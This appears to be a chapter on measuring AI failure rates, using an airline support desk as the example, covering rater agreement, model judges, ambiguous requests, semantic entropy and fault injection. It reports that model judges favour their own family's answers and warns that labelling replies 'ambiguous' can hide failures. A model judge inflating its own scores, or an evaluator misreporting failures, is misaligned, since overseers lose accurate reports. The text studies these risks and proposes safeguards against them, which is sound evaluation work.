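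### How much agreement is due to chance

Trained raters have the time and the written criterion that customers lack. The airline can test how consistently they apply it by having two of them judge the same 100 replies:

| | Second rater accepts | Second rater rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First rater accepts | 80 | 6 |
| First rater rejects | 6 | 8 |

They agree on 88 replies, so their raw agreement is 0.88. But each rater accepts 86 of the 100, so they would often agree even if they gave verdicts at random at that rate. Both would accept 0.86 × 0.86 = 74% of the replies and both would reject 0.14 × 0.14 = 2%, which makes about 76% agreement by chance. *Cohen's kappa* (κ) measures how far the raters exceed that level:

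κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e) = (0.88 − 0.759)/(1 − 0.759) ≈ 0.50,

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. These raters achieved half of the possible improvement on chance.

Kappa is much lower than raw agreement because most replies are acceptable, and agreeing on those is easy. Of the 20 replies that at least one rater rejected, both rejected only 8. This matters because dependability analysis counts rejected replies. If good and bad replies were equally common, the raters might both accept 44, both reject 44 and split on the other 12. Raw agreement would still be 0.88, but kappa would be 0.76.

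Kappa therefore depends on the mix of replies as well as on the raters. The physicians in the German study agreed on 84.1% of answers on average, with a mean kappa of 0.612. They agreed on 89.1% of the answers from a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and 82.9% of those from the larger Gemma 3 27B. Yet kappa was lower for the small model (0.618 against 0.656), because only 13.6% of its answers were correct and the physicians would have agreed on many rejections by chance. It is best to publish the whole table of counts so that readers can calculate either measure.

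### Setting up a model judge

The prompt for a model judge normally contains the criterion, the request, the output and the verdicts that the judge may give. It may also include a reference answer or a source document. The airline could supply the refund policy, the ticket details, the customer's message and the reply, and ask whether every statement about deadlines agrees with the policy, with "yes", "no" and "unknown" as the allowed verdicts. Including the policy lets the airline check a disputed verdict against the text. It also means that the judge doesn't have to rely on its training data, which can't contain a rule that the airline changed last week.

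Ugarte, Valle and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRAL*, set up a judge for harmful content. It could answer "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown" and had to give a reason. The prompt told it not to assess whether the information was correct, so a false but harmless reply would pass. They tried several models in this role on 353 safe and 353 unsafe outputs that they had labelled by hand, running each model 20 times. The average results for four of them were:

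| Judge | Unsafe outputs judged safe | Safe outputs judged unsafe | No verdict (of all 706) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Llama 2 | 2% | 17% | 15% |
| Mistral | 28% | 0.6% | 20% |
| Llama Guard | 64% | 3% | 0% |

These models are all old now, but the table shows that judges given the same instructions can fail in very different ways. Llama Guard, which Meta designed for this task, missed most of the unsafe outputs, while Llama 2 missed almost none but raised many false alarms. GPT-3.5 was the most accurate, but it had also written all the test outputs.

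A judge model's prompt often includes a few sample outputs with the correct verdicts, and the balance of these examples can affect the result. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes tests on two question-answering benchmarks that kept the answers fixed and varied only the share of examples marked as acceptable. When most examples were acceptable, the measured accuracy of the answers rose by 26.8 points on one benchmark and 15.6 on the other. An equal skew towards rejection left the judge's verdicts in line with human consensus. For the airline, an unbalanced set of examples could therefore hide failures. The remedy is to balance the examples and average the results over at least four different selections of them.

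### How accurate model judges are

Philipp and colleagues gave nine model judges the same criterion and the same three verdicts as the physicians. As a human baseline, they compared each physician's verdicts with the majority of the other nine on 200 questions that all ten had judged. The average kappa was 0.709. The best model judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, agreed about as closely with the majority of all ten physicians, with a kappa of 0.694, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini reached 0.616 and Gemma 3 4B only 0.327.

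Five of the judges also assessed their own answers, and four of them accepted these answers 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points more often than judges from other model families did. Judges were usually more lenient towards related models too. Philipp and colleagues call this bias, but a judge lenient towards every model would produce the same gap, so the measure probably mixes self-preference with general leniency, either of which would make a failure rate too low.

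The model judges also abstained much less than people. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine judges abstained on 0.51% or less of answers overall, including the two that agreed best with the physicians, which never abstained. Allowing a judge to return the verdict "unknown" evidently does not ensure that it will. An airline that relied on such a judge would report almost no undecided outputs, however many hard cases there were.

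*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports the largest recent comparison, with 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments. Each judge chose the better of two responses. On JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of responses in which one is objectively correct, kappa ranged from 0.271 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6. On MT-Bench, which records people's preferences, kappa for all 21 judges was between 0.376 and 0.511. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. A judge that predicts people's preferences well can evidently still be poor at recognising correct responses, so an analyst who counts failures should choose a judge by how well it identifies correct responses.

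Norman and colleagues emphasise that raw agreement on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa. Much of this gap probably arises because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties. They attribute the gap to balanced labels, which they say raise chance agreement, but balanced labels lower it. With three equally common labels, raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of 0.78, not the 0.48 they report.

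Their bias measurements are more straightforward. They showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first response half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, while Qwen 3 8B was 19 points away. Among the judges they tested for repeatability, Qwen 3 8B also scored highest, at 0.992 out of 1, which shows that a judge can reliably repeat the same mistakes. The preference for longer responses, well known in older judges, had almost disappeared. The airline can avoid order bias by showing the judge one reply at a time, as *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) did in its study of an AI dental coach.

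### Cheap verdicts and shared mistakes

The strongest argument for model judges is their low cost. In April 2026, the judges that Norman and colleagues tested had list prices between $0.15 and $5 per million input tokens (word-pieces). If each reply, the policy and the criterion total 1,000 tokens, judging 100,000 replies costs between $15 and $500, plus a small charge for generating the verdicts. A person who needed a minute per reply would take nearly 1,700 hours.

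Model judges can also be consistent. Norman and colleagues cite work in which judges gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time with random sampling turned off, but as little as 70% of the time with it on. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a 2023 study in which strong judges matched human preferences in general chat more than 80% of the time. That was about as often as people matched one another, according to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026).

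The main objection is that the judge may make the same mistakes as the model it judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites research by Goel and colleagues, who found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Suppose the airline's model and its judge have learned the same false claim about passengers' legal rights. When the model includes the claim in a reply, the judge approves it, and running the judge again gives the same verdict. If the airline treats this approval as evidence that the reply is correct, its reasoning is circular.

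Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Philipp and colleagues searched for the best panel of up to seven model judges. The five-judge panel they selected scored 0.695, compared with 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone. They chose the panel on the same 200 questions they used to score it, which should have inflated its score. Other researchers have had better results with panels of small judges from different model families. A larger judge is not guaranteed to be right either. Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026) compare small models with a larger "expert" model in *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, but they say explicitly that the expert is not an oracle.

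When a source document covers a fact, a model judge can check the output against the document instead of relying on its own knowledge. A model judge is therefore useful to the airline for checking deadlines and amounts, which the policy states. The airline has much less reason to trust one on a question of law when the prompt contains no legal text, or on what a customer probably meant.

### Validating a judge on replies labelled by people

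Before relying on a model judge, the airline should compare its verdicts with those of people on the same replies. The following procedure combines the advice of Norman and colleagues and *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* with ordinary sampling practice:

1. Draw a random sample of real replies. Add extra replies that the judge rejected, and record how many there were to choose from.
2. Have two people judge each reply by the written criterion, without seeing the judge's verdict or each other's. Let them answer "undecided".
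3. Report their raw agreement and kappa, and have the person with authority over each property settle the disagreements.
4. Fix the judge's model version, prompt and examples, and run it at least three times. If it compares replies, run it in both orders.
5. Count misses, false alarms and undecided outputs separately.
6. Repeat the comparison for each new kind of request, and whenever the model or prompt changes.

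The extra replies matter because failures are rare. If 5% of replies are wrong, a random sample of 400 contains about 20 wrong ones. A judge that missed four of them would have a measured miss rate of 20%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 6% to 44%. That range is too wide to help much in correcting the failure rate for the judge's mistakes.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites a finding that uncertain labels can make a machine look as good as a person. If two human raters agree only 70% of the time, a machine judge that agrees with each of them 70% of the time matches human performance, but this may only show that the criterion is vague.

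Mughal and Bilal validated a model in this way for their review. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted 2,245 publications into 178 to keep and 2,067 to exclude. The two researchers then checked all 178 and a random sample of 207 exclusions, without seeing the model's decisions or each other's. They agreed with each other on 90.4% of these publications, with a kappa of 0.79, and settled the rest under fixed rules. By their final verdicts, the model had wrongly kept 64 of the 178 and wrongly excluded one of the 207.

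Mughal and Bilal report that the model found 114 of the 115 relevant publications in the checked set, or 99.1%. But they checked only about one in ten of the publications the model excluded, so the single miss suggests roughly ten misses in total, which would mean the model found about 92% of the relevant publications. They estimate nine further misses among the unchecked exclusions, with a range from 0 to about 50. An airline that checked every reply its judge rejected and a tenth of those it accepted would need to make the same adjustment.

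### When a model writes the wrong answers too

Real mistakes are scarce, so many researchers test judges on wrong answers that they have a language model write. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a July 2026 experiment in which this went wrong. DeepSeek wrote a correct and a false answer for each of several hundred Turkish texts, and three judges chose between them. One judge, GLM, scored about 64%, compared with 96% on an English test set.

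The 32-point gap seemed reliable because it appeared with 50 texts and remained with 500. Ballı offered a plausible explanation, that GLM had limited training on languages other than Chinese and English. GLM scored 100% when a different model wrote the answers, which seemed to show that something about DeepSeek's false answers misled it.

Ballı then read the answers and found that the software applied the same five-token limit to the judges' one-letter verdicts and to the answers that DeepSeek wrote. As a result, 81% of the false answers were the beginnings of polite phrases such as "Of course", 12% were copies of the correct answer, and the rest were other fragments. After Ballı corrected the limit, GLM scored 100% on DeepSeek's answers too. The earlier checks had missed the fault because they examined only the judges' verdicts.

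Ballı argues that no mechanical check can tell a false answer that the software has cut off from one that is merely short, so somebody has to read them. This is true of many individual answers, but a program could have found the exact copies, and an average length of two words should have raised suspicion. Ballı recommends reporting the lengths and the share of damaged items, as well as reading 15 to 20 items from each source before calculating any statistics. The number that someone has to read to have probability C of seeing at least one faulty item is

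n ≥ ln(1 − C)/ln(1 − p),

where p is the share of faulty items. For a 99% chance, 13 items are enough if 30% are faulty, but it takes 44 if 10% are.

Wrong answers made by a fixed rule, such as the airline's copies of approved replies with a false deadline, are easier to check because a program can confirm that every copy differs from the original. Ballı changed a number in 30 of 50 sentences and deliberately left the other 20 unchanged, and a simple comparison found all 20. But such replies contain only the mistakes that somebody thought to program. A judge that catches every false deadline may still approve a reply that leaves out a condition, so the airline also needs real wrong replies that people have labelled.

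## Telling an ambiguous output from a wrong one

Labelers can't mark some replies right or wrong until they decide what the customer meant. On a Monday, a customer asks the airline's support desk, "Can I change my flight on Friday?" Changes close 48 hours before departure, and the model answers "Yes". If her flight leaves on Friday, the reply is right, because she has until Wednesday to change it. If she flies on Saturday and plans to make the change on Friday, the reply is wrong, because she will be too late.

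An output is *semantically ambiguous* when the verdict on it depends on which of several reasonable readings the judge adopts. A *plain error* is wrong under all of them. Counting every ambiguous output as a failure overstates the failure rate, and excusing them all understates it.

### Where the ambiguity lies

The request in the flight example is ambiguous because "on Friday" can describe either the flight or the change. Other requests are grammatically clear but leave something out. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one.

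A reply can also be ambiguous when the request is clear. Suppose a customer asks on Monday for the last day to claim a refund, and the deadline is that Friday. If the reply is "You have until next Friday", she could take it to mean eleven days away instead of four, without noticing the ambiguity, and miss the deadline. The airline could sensibly require replies about deadlines and amounts to be true under every reasonable reading, which would make this one a failure.

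Sometimes the request and the reply are both clear, but the failure criterion is vague in borderline cases. "As our website already explains, you have 30 days" has one meaning, but two raters may disagree about whether it is polite. Similarly, in the Basic Economy dispute, everyone understood the model's proposal, and only the purpose of the rule was unsettled. Asking the customer what she meant won't help in such cases, because whoever owns the criterion has to make it more precise.

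An oracle may also hesitate because it lacks knowledge. Raters who have never seen the refund policy can't say whether "You have 30 days" is right, and they may well disagree. Showing them the policy resolves the doubt, because the sentence has one meaning and the policy gives one answer. The policy would not help them judge "Yes" in the flight example. A request is ambiguous when raters don't know which question the customer asked, but if everyone understands the question the same way and the raters don't know the answer, they lack knowledge.

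Researchers also use "ambiguity" for questions that have several right answers. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?", to which metformin and several other drugs are plausible answers. The acceptable set is larger, but a reply that names any acceptable drug is correct without anyone having to choose a reading of the question. Conflicting evidence is a separate problem. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) includes questions such as "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?", where the sources support both yes and no. An oracle may have to leave undecided whether an answer is correct, even if everybody agrees on what the question means.

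### One request, four replies

The table below gives judgments of four possible replies to the flight question, first based on the message alone and then with a booking record that shows a single flight, on Saturday.

| Reply | If the flight leaves on Friday | If she changes a Saturday flight on Friday | Verdict from the message alone | Verdict with the booking record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | Right | Wrong | Reading-dependent | Plain error |
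| "No" | Wrong | Right | Reading-dependent | Correct |
| "Yes, up to a year after departure" | Wrong | Wrong | Plain error | Plain error |
| "You can change a Friday flight until Wednesday and a Saturday flight until Thursday" | Right | Right | Correct | Correct |

An ambiguous request evidently doesn't make every reply to it ambiguous. No reading rescues the promise of a year, and the last reply is right whatever the customer meant. In terms of the acceptable set, each reading r of request x in context c has its own set A(x, r, c). An output y is correct if it belongs to all of these sets, and a plain error if it belongs to none:

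correct: y ∈ ⋂ᵣ A(x, r, c)  plain error: y ∉ ⋃ᵣ A(x, r, c)

An output that is right under some readings and wrong under others is reading-dependent. The booking record changes the context and rules out the reading in which the flight leaves on Friday, so "Yes" is an error. If the record instead showed her flying three weeks later, she would presumably mean to make the change on Friday, and "Yes" would be right.

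### A procedure for reaching the verdict

The analyst can treat every doubtful reply in the same way:

1. List the reasonable readings of the request, before looking at the reply. Then do the same for the reply and the criterion if either is unclear.
2. Judge the reply under each reading.
3. If the verdicts differ, add the context that belongs to the request, such as the booking record, the date and any earlier messages, and strike out the readings that it excludes.
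4. If the remaining readings still give different verdicts, ask the requester what she meant, where that is possible.
5. Record the reply as correct, plain error, reading-dependent or undecided.

A reply is "undecided" if the oracle cannot judge it under some reading and the missing verdict could change the result. For example, if a reply is right under one reading and the oracle cannot judge it under the other, it could be either correct or reading-dependent. But a reply that is right under one reading and wrong under another is reading-dependent, even if the oracle cannot judge it under a third.

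The hardest step is deciding which readings are reasonable. Tang and colleagues' definition of a valid clarification provides part of a test. A clarification is a reworded question that makes one reading explicit. To be valid, it must have exactly one answer, which must also be a valid answer to the original question. Two clarifications with the same answer count as one. "Can I change my flight, which leaves on Friday?" passes, while "Can I change my seat on Friday?" is a different question. Tang and colleagues concede that a clarification with an unrelated meaning could pass if it happened to have the same answer. This would happen often with yes-or-no questions, so the airline would need a person to check the meaning as well.

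A reading also has to be likely enough to matter. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) point out that "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?" probably refers to the American bill, although Canada and Australia also have ten-dollar notes. They use a language model to estimate how plausible each reading is. An airline could instead show the message alone to ten people and keep any reading that at least one of them proposes. The cut-off is arbitrary, so the written criterion should state it.

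An analyst counting failures doesn't need to separate readings that lead to the same verdict. Nahum and colleagues call this *latent ambiguity*. Their example is "What is the tallest building in the world?", which may have the same answer whether people measure to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. The difference can still matter later in a conversation, such as when the next question is how tall the building is, so an analyst who judges whole conversations should keep both readings on the list.

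Asking the requester works best soon after the exchange, because a customer who has since missed her chance to change the flight may remember her question differently. It is also better to ask "Which day does your flight leave?" than "Did our reply mislead you?", which suggests an answer.

A system can reveal a misunderstanding when it replies by showing how it interpreted the request. Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023), in *What It Wants Me To Say*, built a spreadsheet assistant that turned a request into code, ran it, and described the code's steps in plain words that the user could edit and resubmit. In a study with 24 people, these descriptions helped users recover from failures better than general advice on wording requests did. The airline's system could similarly begin its reply with "For your flight on Friday", which a customer with a Saturday flight could correct immediately. The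 analyst could also see which meaning the system had used.

### When failing to ask is itself a failure

Some replies are poor because the model should have asked a question before answering. Tang and colleagues distinguish *world ambiguity*, the number of correct answers a question has, from *model ambiguity*, the number of those answers a particular model can give. They propose that a model should abstain if it can give none, answer if it can give one, and ask which the user meant if it can give several.

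This is a sensible rule for a model but a poor failure criterion. Suppose a model has learned about the 2016 Jungle Book film but not the 1967 one. Under the rule it should answer "Scarlett Johansson", which is wrong for a user who meant the 1967 film. The gap in what the model learned may explain the failure, but it doesn't make the answer more useful to her. The airline should define failure by the readings its customers might reasonably intend, and consider what the model had learned when investigating the cause.

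Whether a question is worth asking depends on what a wrong guess would cost. If the likeliest reading has probability p, a wrong answer costs L and a clarifying question costs q, asking is better than guessing when

(1 − p) × L > q.

If one customer in ten means the Saturday flight and would lose 150 euros by waiting until Friday, guessing costs 15 euros per reply on average. Asking a short question takes the customer perhaps a minute. Guessing about the Jungle Book is more defensible because a wrong guess would do little harm. When one sentence can cover both readings, as in the table's last row, that reply is usually better than a guess or a question.

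The airline's criterion could therefore treat silently choosing a reading as a severity 3 failure when another reasonable reading would cost the customer money and the context doesn't show which is meant. A needless question should count against the model too. If the booking record is in the prompt, asking for the day of the flight makes the customer write again, which is a severity 2 failure.

The first of these rules is strict, because it counts "Yes" as a failure even if the customer turns out to be flying on Friday and the reply was right by luck. An airline that finds this too harsh can record the missing clarifying question as a defect and count a failure only when the customer meant the other reading.

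Telling a model to ask when in doubt may not be enough. Tang and colleagues cite Su and Cardie, who found that models often recognise an ambiguous question when asked about it directly, yet answer it anyway in ordinary use. In their own experiments, Tang and colleagues put the answer-clarify-abstain rule in the prompt, but this brought little consistent improvement over a general instruction to clarify when necessary. A longer procedure worked better. The model lists possible answers, writes a clarified question for each, and answers each clarified question several times. The procedure keeps only the answers that the model repeats reliably, though these may still be wrong, and the number left determines whether the model should answer, ask or abstain.

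### What collections of ambiguous questions can show

Researchers have built test sets in which people have listed the possible readings. The best known is AmbigQA, published by Min and colleagues in 2020. It extends Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into Google, by adding a reworded question and an answer for each reading. According to Staliūnaitė and colleagues, Min and colleagues found that more than half of the questions were ambiguous. One question asks for the most common type of rock in Earth's crust, which is mafic rock for the oceanic crust and granite for the continental crust.

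With one answer listed per reading, an analyst can apply the procedure mechanically. An answer that matches none of the listed ones is an error, an answer that matches one is reading-dependent, and an answer that covers them all is correct. Researchers seldom score this way. Staliūnaitė and colleagues follow the common practice of comparing a model's answer with each listed answer and keeping the best match, so "granite" counts as correct even though it would be wrong for someone asking about the ocean floor. This is reasonable for measuring what a model knows, but it would make a support desk look more reliable than its customers find it.

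Tang and colleagues consider AmbigQA's annotations frequently incomplete or noisy, and curated a cleaner set of 100 questions, mostly from the same source. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was asked to list all the plausible answers to each question in a single attempt, and its average F1 was 68 out of 100 on the cleaner set and 47 on a sample of 1,000 AmbigQA questions. Tang and colleagues think annotation errors probably explain the gap, although the curated questions may also be easier. If the annotations omit a reading, an answer that is right under that reading can be mistaken for an error and counted as a failure.

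Test sets can contain ambiguous questions even when they weren't designed to. Staliūnaitė and colleagues estimate that about 16% of the questions in TriviaQA, a quiz collection, are ambiguous, though researchers generally treat each question as having one answer. They labelled the questions with a language model, following a method that other researchers had checked against human judgement. Customers typing quick messages on a phone probably produce more ambiguity than quiz writers, who try to avoid it.

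### Why varied answers can mean two things

Another way to look for trouble is to ask a model the same question several times. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sample several answers (ten in most of their experiments), group them by meaning, and measure how widely they are spread over the groups. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. The simplest version of their measure, *semantic entropy*, needs only the answers themselves:

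SE = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, with pₖ = nₖ/N,

where nₖ of the N answers fall into group k. If all ten answers mean the same, the entropy is 0. If they divide evenly between two meanings, it is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so another run may give a different one. When prompted for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, one model sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a similar wrong one. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, meaning that a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and entropy calculated by counting different wordings as different answers gave 69%.

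They acknowledge that the method, like other comparisons of repeated samples, misses consistent mistakes. Grouping by meaning also requires some judgement. In one example, the method separated answers of "1998" from answers of "1 October 1998" and flagged a model whose answers were apparently all correct.

For ambiguity, the trouble is that different causes can produce the same spread. Suppose the airline sends the flight question to its model ten times, without the booking record, and gets "Yes" seven times and "No" three times. The entropy is

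−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.61.

Now suppose it asks how long customers have to claim a refund, without supplying the policy, and gets "30 days" seven times and "14 days" three times. The entropy is again 0.61. Every reply in the flight example is right under one of the readings, but the refund policy has only one answer, so at least three of these ten replies are wrong.

Tomov and colleagues prove that no formula applied only to a model's distribution of answers can separate these cases. They compare the model's distribution p with the true distribution p\*, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

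KL(p\*‖p) = Σ p\* ln(p\*/p),

which is 0 when the two match. If the true answers really divide 70 to 30, a model that also divides 70 to 30 has a divergence of 0. If only the less frequent answer is correct, the divergence is ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2. The model's answers are the same in both cases.

They then tested existing measures in practice. For questions with several correct answers, they estimated the true distribution from how often Wikipedia states each fact. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", for example, they counted 188 statements for Elsa and 91 for Anna. They scored how well semantic entropy ranked questions by the model's divergence from the truth, with 0.5 being chance. It scored between 0.73 and 0.91 on ordinary TriviaQA questions, but only 0.57 to 0.67 on the questions they had adapted from AmbigQA and 0.52 to 0.59 on those from MAQA, a collection of questions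 with many correct answers.

The proof is convincing, but the experiment is less directly relevant to failure counts than it may appear. A model that always answered "Elsa" would be infinitely far from the true distribution by this measure, even though every answer would be correct. Staliūnaitė and colleagues provide more relevant evidence, because they tried to predict whether an answer was right or wrong. All six measures they tested predicted this better on unambiguous questions. When ambiguity was high, the error rate was about the same whether semantic entropy was low or high. Taking ambiguity into account improved the scores of some measures by more than 10 points.

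Their results also suggest that semantic entropy is a poor detector of ambiguity. In one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy separated ambiguous AmbigQA questions from unambiguous ones with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance. Signals from inside the model reached 0.71 to 0.73, but an analyst who sees only the replies cannot use them.

*MAQA* (2024) reports that uncertainty measures lost much more accuracy on questions with many correct answers than on AmbigQA's ambiguous questions. It attributes this to the fact that most ambiguous questions still call for a single answer. The 2025 scores are also lower for the questions from MAQA. When responding to an ambiguous question, a model may often settle on one reading and answer it consistently, which would keep the entropy low and hide the ambiguity.

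Nahum and colleagues therefore calculate entropy over readings of the question instead of over answers. They have a language model write clarifications of the question, then group those with the same meaning into one reading. If a model wrote five clarifications of the flight question, three about a flight on Friday and two about a change made on Friday, the entropy would be 0.67. The refund question has one reading, so its entropy would be 0. This measure separates the two examples, which semantic entropy could not do.

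The practical gain is small so far. Averaged over three test sets, their method detected ambiguity with an AUROC of 0.633, compared with 0.609 for methods that use answers, while producing 4 to 26 times fewer tokens. That is accurate enough to help the airline choose which messages people should look at first, but not to determine whether a particular reply should be labelled "reading-dependent".

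### When several ratings are defensible

Human raters give a more direct view of ambiguity, provided that the rating form lets them report it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares *forced-choice* forms, on which a rater picks one option, such as "yes" or "no", with *response-set* forms, on which a rater selects every option they consider reasonable. People usually calculate rater agreement from forced choices, which don't show whether a rater was sure or found both verdicts defensible.

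Suppose 100 raters consider whether a blunt reply is polite enough. Fifty find only "acceptable" reasonable, ten find only "unacceptable" reasonable, and forty could defend either. If the form forces a choice, and a share f of the forty choose "acceptable", the share of all raters who choose it is

0.5 + 0.4f.

This is 86% when f = 0.9 and 54% when f = 0.1. An airline that fails a reply when at least 30% of raters reject it would pass this reply in the first case and fail it in the second, even though the raters' opinions are the same. Even a minor instruction, such as to be strict when in doubt, could change f.

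A model judge may decide doubtful cases differently from people, which can make it look better or worse than it is. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial language models as judges of whether online comments were toxic. The judge selected by the usual validation methods performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for several defensible ratings. Toxicity is a vague concept, so the effect is probably much smaller for refund deadlines, but it is a good reason to be careful with politeness and relevance.

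Their model also separates differences of interpretation from lapses of attention. If a rater approves "You have 70 days" because she misread the policy, her vote is not evidence of ambiguity. The airline can estimate how common such lapses are by having raters judge some replies a second time.

Guerdan and colleagues suggest that a form with only "yes" and "no" could add "maybe", as long as the instructions reserve it for cases where both answers are reasonable. The airline needs a separate option for "I don't know", like "abstain" in the German study of medical answers, because a single option for both would mix ambiguous replies with replies that only need a better-informed judge.

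### Where the fault lies

Once the analyst has established that "Yes" was a failure, the airline will want to know what to fix. In the vocabulary of the 2004 taxonomy, the fault could lie in the request, the specification or the model:

| Fault | In the flight example | Kind of fault | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | The customer doesn't mention which day she flies | External omission during use | State the day and run the request again |
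| Inadequate specification | The instructions don't tell the model to look up the booking or ask | Omission during development | Add the instruction and run it again |
| Defect in the model | The model has the instruction and the booking record but still answers "Yes" | Internal fault from development | The reply stays wrong after both changes |

The request is rarely the only thing to blame. Avižienis and colleagues classify faults that come from users as *interaction faults*, but they add that an external fault can usually do harm only if the system already has an internal fault, which they call a *vulnerability*. A desk that answers ambiguous messages without checking the booking has such a vulnerability. It is also debatable whether the customer committed a fault, since she wrote an ordinary English sentence and the desk exists to handle those.

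An inadequate specification may result from a decision. For example, the airline might have told its model never to ask questions, to keep conversations short. Avižienis and colleagues call this kind of trade-off a deliberate, non-malicious fault. They also note that several faults often contribute to one failure, so an analyst who finds an unclear request should keep looking for other faults.

The boundary between request and specification is blurred in these systems because, as Dobslaw and colleagues point out, a prompt both supplies the input and modifies the system's behaviour. The airline's software inserts the customer's message into a template of instructions, and the model receives both as one text. Rerunning the request with one part changed is more informative than arguing over the boundary. Each version needs several runs, because a single different reply could be due to chance.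 Anthropic's test of a more explicit ticket policy was such an experiment.

Recording the cause separately from the failure also helps. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) does this for 385 faults in open-source software for AI agents, listing each fault's type, visible symptom and root cause. One root cause is "configuration ambiguity", which in one case led a developer to set up a language model wrongly. The study excludes user mistakes, such as a faulty installation, because it covers defects in the software. An airline that copied this exclusion when counting failures would leave out every case in which it blamed the customer's wording. Those cases should be counted, because the customer who relied on "Yes" has missed her chance to change the flight, whatever the cause.

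### "Ambiguous" as an excuse

A sceptic could object that this lets the airline hide failures. Almost any sentence has a second reading if someone looks hard enough. Suppose 40 of 1,000 replies are wrong under the obvious reading, and the analyst finds other readings that make 30 of them right. If she drops those 30 from the failure count, the failure rate falls from 4% to 1% without any benefit to customers.

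The objection is reasonable, particularly when the people who decide which outputs are ambiguous are also responsible for the failure rate. But it doesn't justify dropping the category, because marking "Yes" as correct or incorrect would still require choosing a reading, and would only hide that choice. A hostile tester could also abuse ambiguity in the opposite way, failing a good reply by inventing a reading that no customer would intend.

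The best protection is to label the requests before anyone sees the replies. Two people with no stake in the result read the 1,000 messages and write down the reasonable readings of each. If they find 60 messages ambiguous, only replies to those 60 can later count as reading-dependent because of the request. Wrong replies will probably be more common among the 60 than among the other 940. An analyst who wants to excuse a reply to one of the 940 has to reopen the list, and should then also recheck the requests that received correct replies. Nobody can label an unclear reply or a vague criterion in advance, so in those cases a second judge should confirm the alternative reading without knowing how it affects the verdict.

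The airline can check the list by asking a random sample of customers what they meant. If nobody in a sample of 50 intended a kind of reading, it is probably too rare to excuse a reply, although a reading that 5% of customers intend would be absent from about 8% of such samples. The analyst should count as context any booking record the airline held, even if its software failed to pass the record to the model. Otherwise the airline could make its replies look more defensible by giving the model less information.

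The airline should publish the number of reading-dependent replies next to the number of plain errors, whatever rule it later uses to include undecided outputs in a rate. If it reports 10 plain errors and 30 reading-dependent replies, and publishes the messages and the readings it accepted, a customer who thinks "Yes" was wrong can count that reply as an error.

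## Classifying outputs in hardware fault-injection experiments

A flipped bit in the computer that runs a model can cause a wrong reply, just as an unclear message or a missing instruction can. Researchers study this by flipping bits on purpose and comparing the model's outputs for the same request with and without the fault. For the airline's classifier, they only had to compare two labels. Generated replies are harder to classify because two correct replies can have completely different wording, and identical replies can still both be wrong.

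### How a campaign works

A *fault-injection campaign* repeats one small experiment many times. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, describe one of the largest, with more than 13 million injections into language models. For a fault in memory, the experiment has five steps:

1. Run the model on a request without a fault and store the output.
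2. Pick one of the model's weights at random and flip two of its bits.
3. Run the model on the same request again.
4. Compare the new output with the fault-free one, with a reference answer, or with both, and record an outcome.
5. Flip the bits back, so that the next experiment starts from a sound model.

To imitate a memory fault, Sun and colleagues flip two bits of a weight, because the error-correcting memory in modern graphics processors (GPUs) repairs a single flipped bit. To imitate an arithmetic fault, they flip one or two bits of an intermediate result while the model is producing one randomly chosen token. This fault affects a single calculation, whereas a damaged weight is used to compute every token. They inject only one fault per run because two in the same few seconds would be very unlikely. They sample fault locations at random because a model has too many bits to test each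 one.

*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the three customary outcomes. Two are familiar from work on classifiers. A masked fault leaves the output unaffected, and a silent data corruption (SDC) makes it wrong without warning. The third is a *detected unrecoverable error*, in which the program crashes. A run that hangs is best grouped with the crashes, if the researchers have set a time limit.

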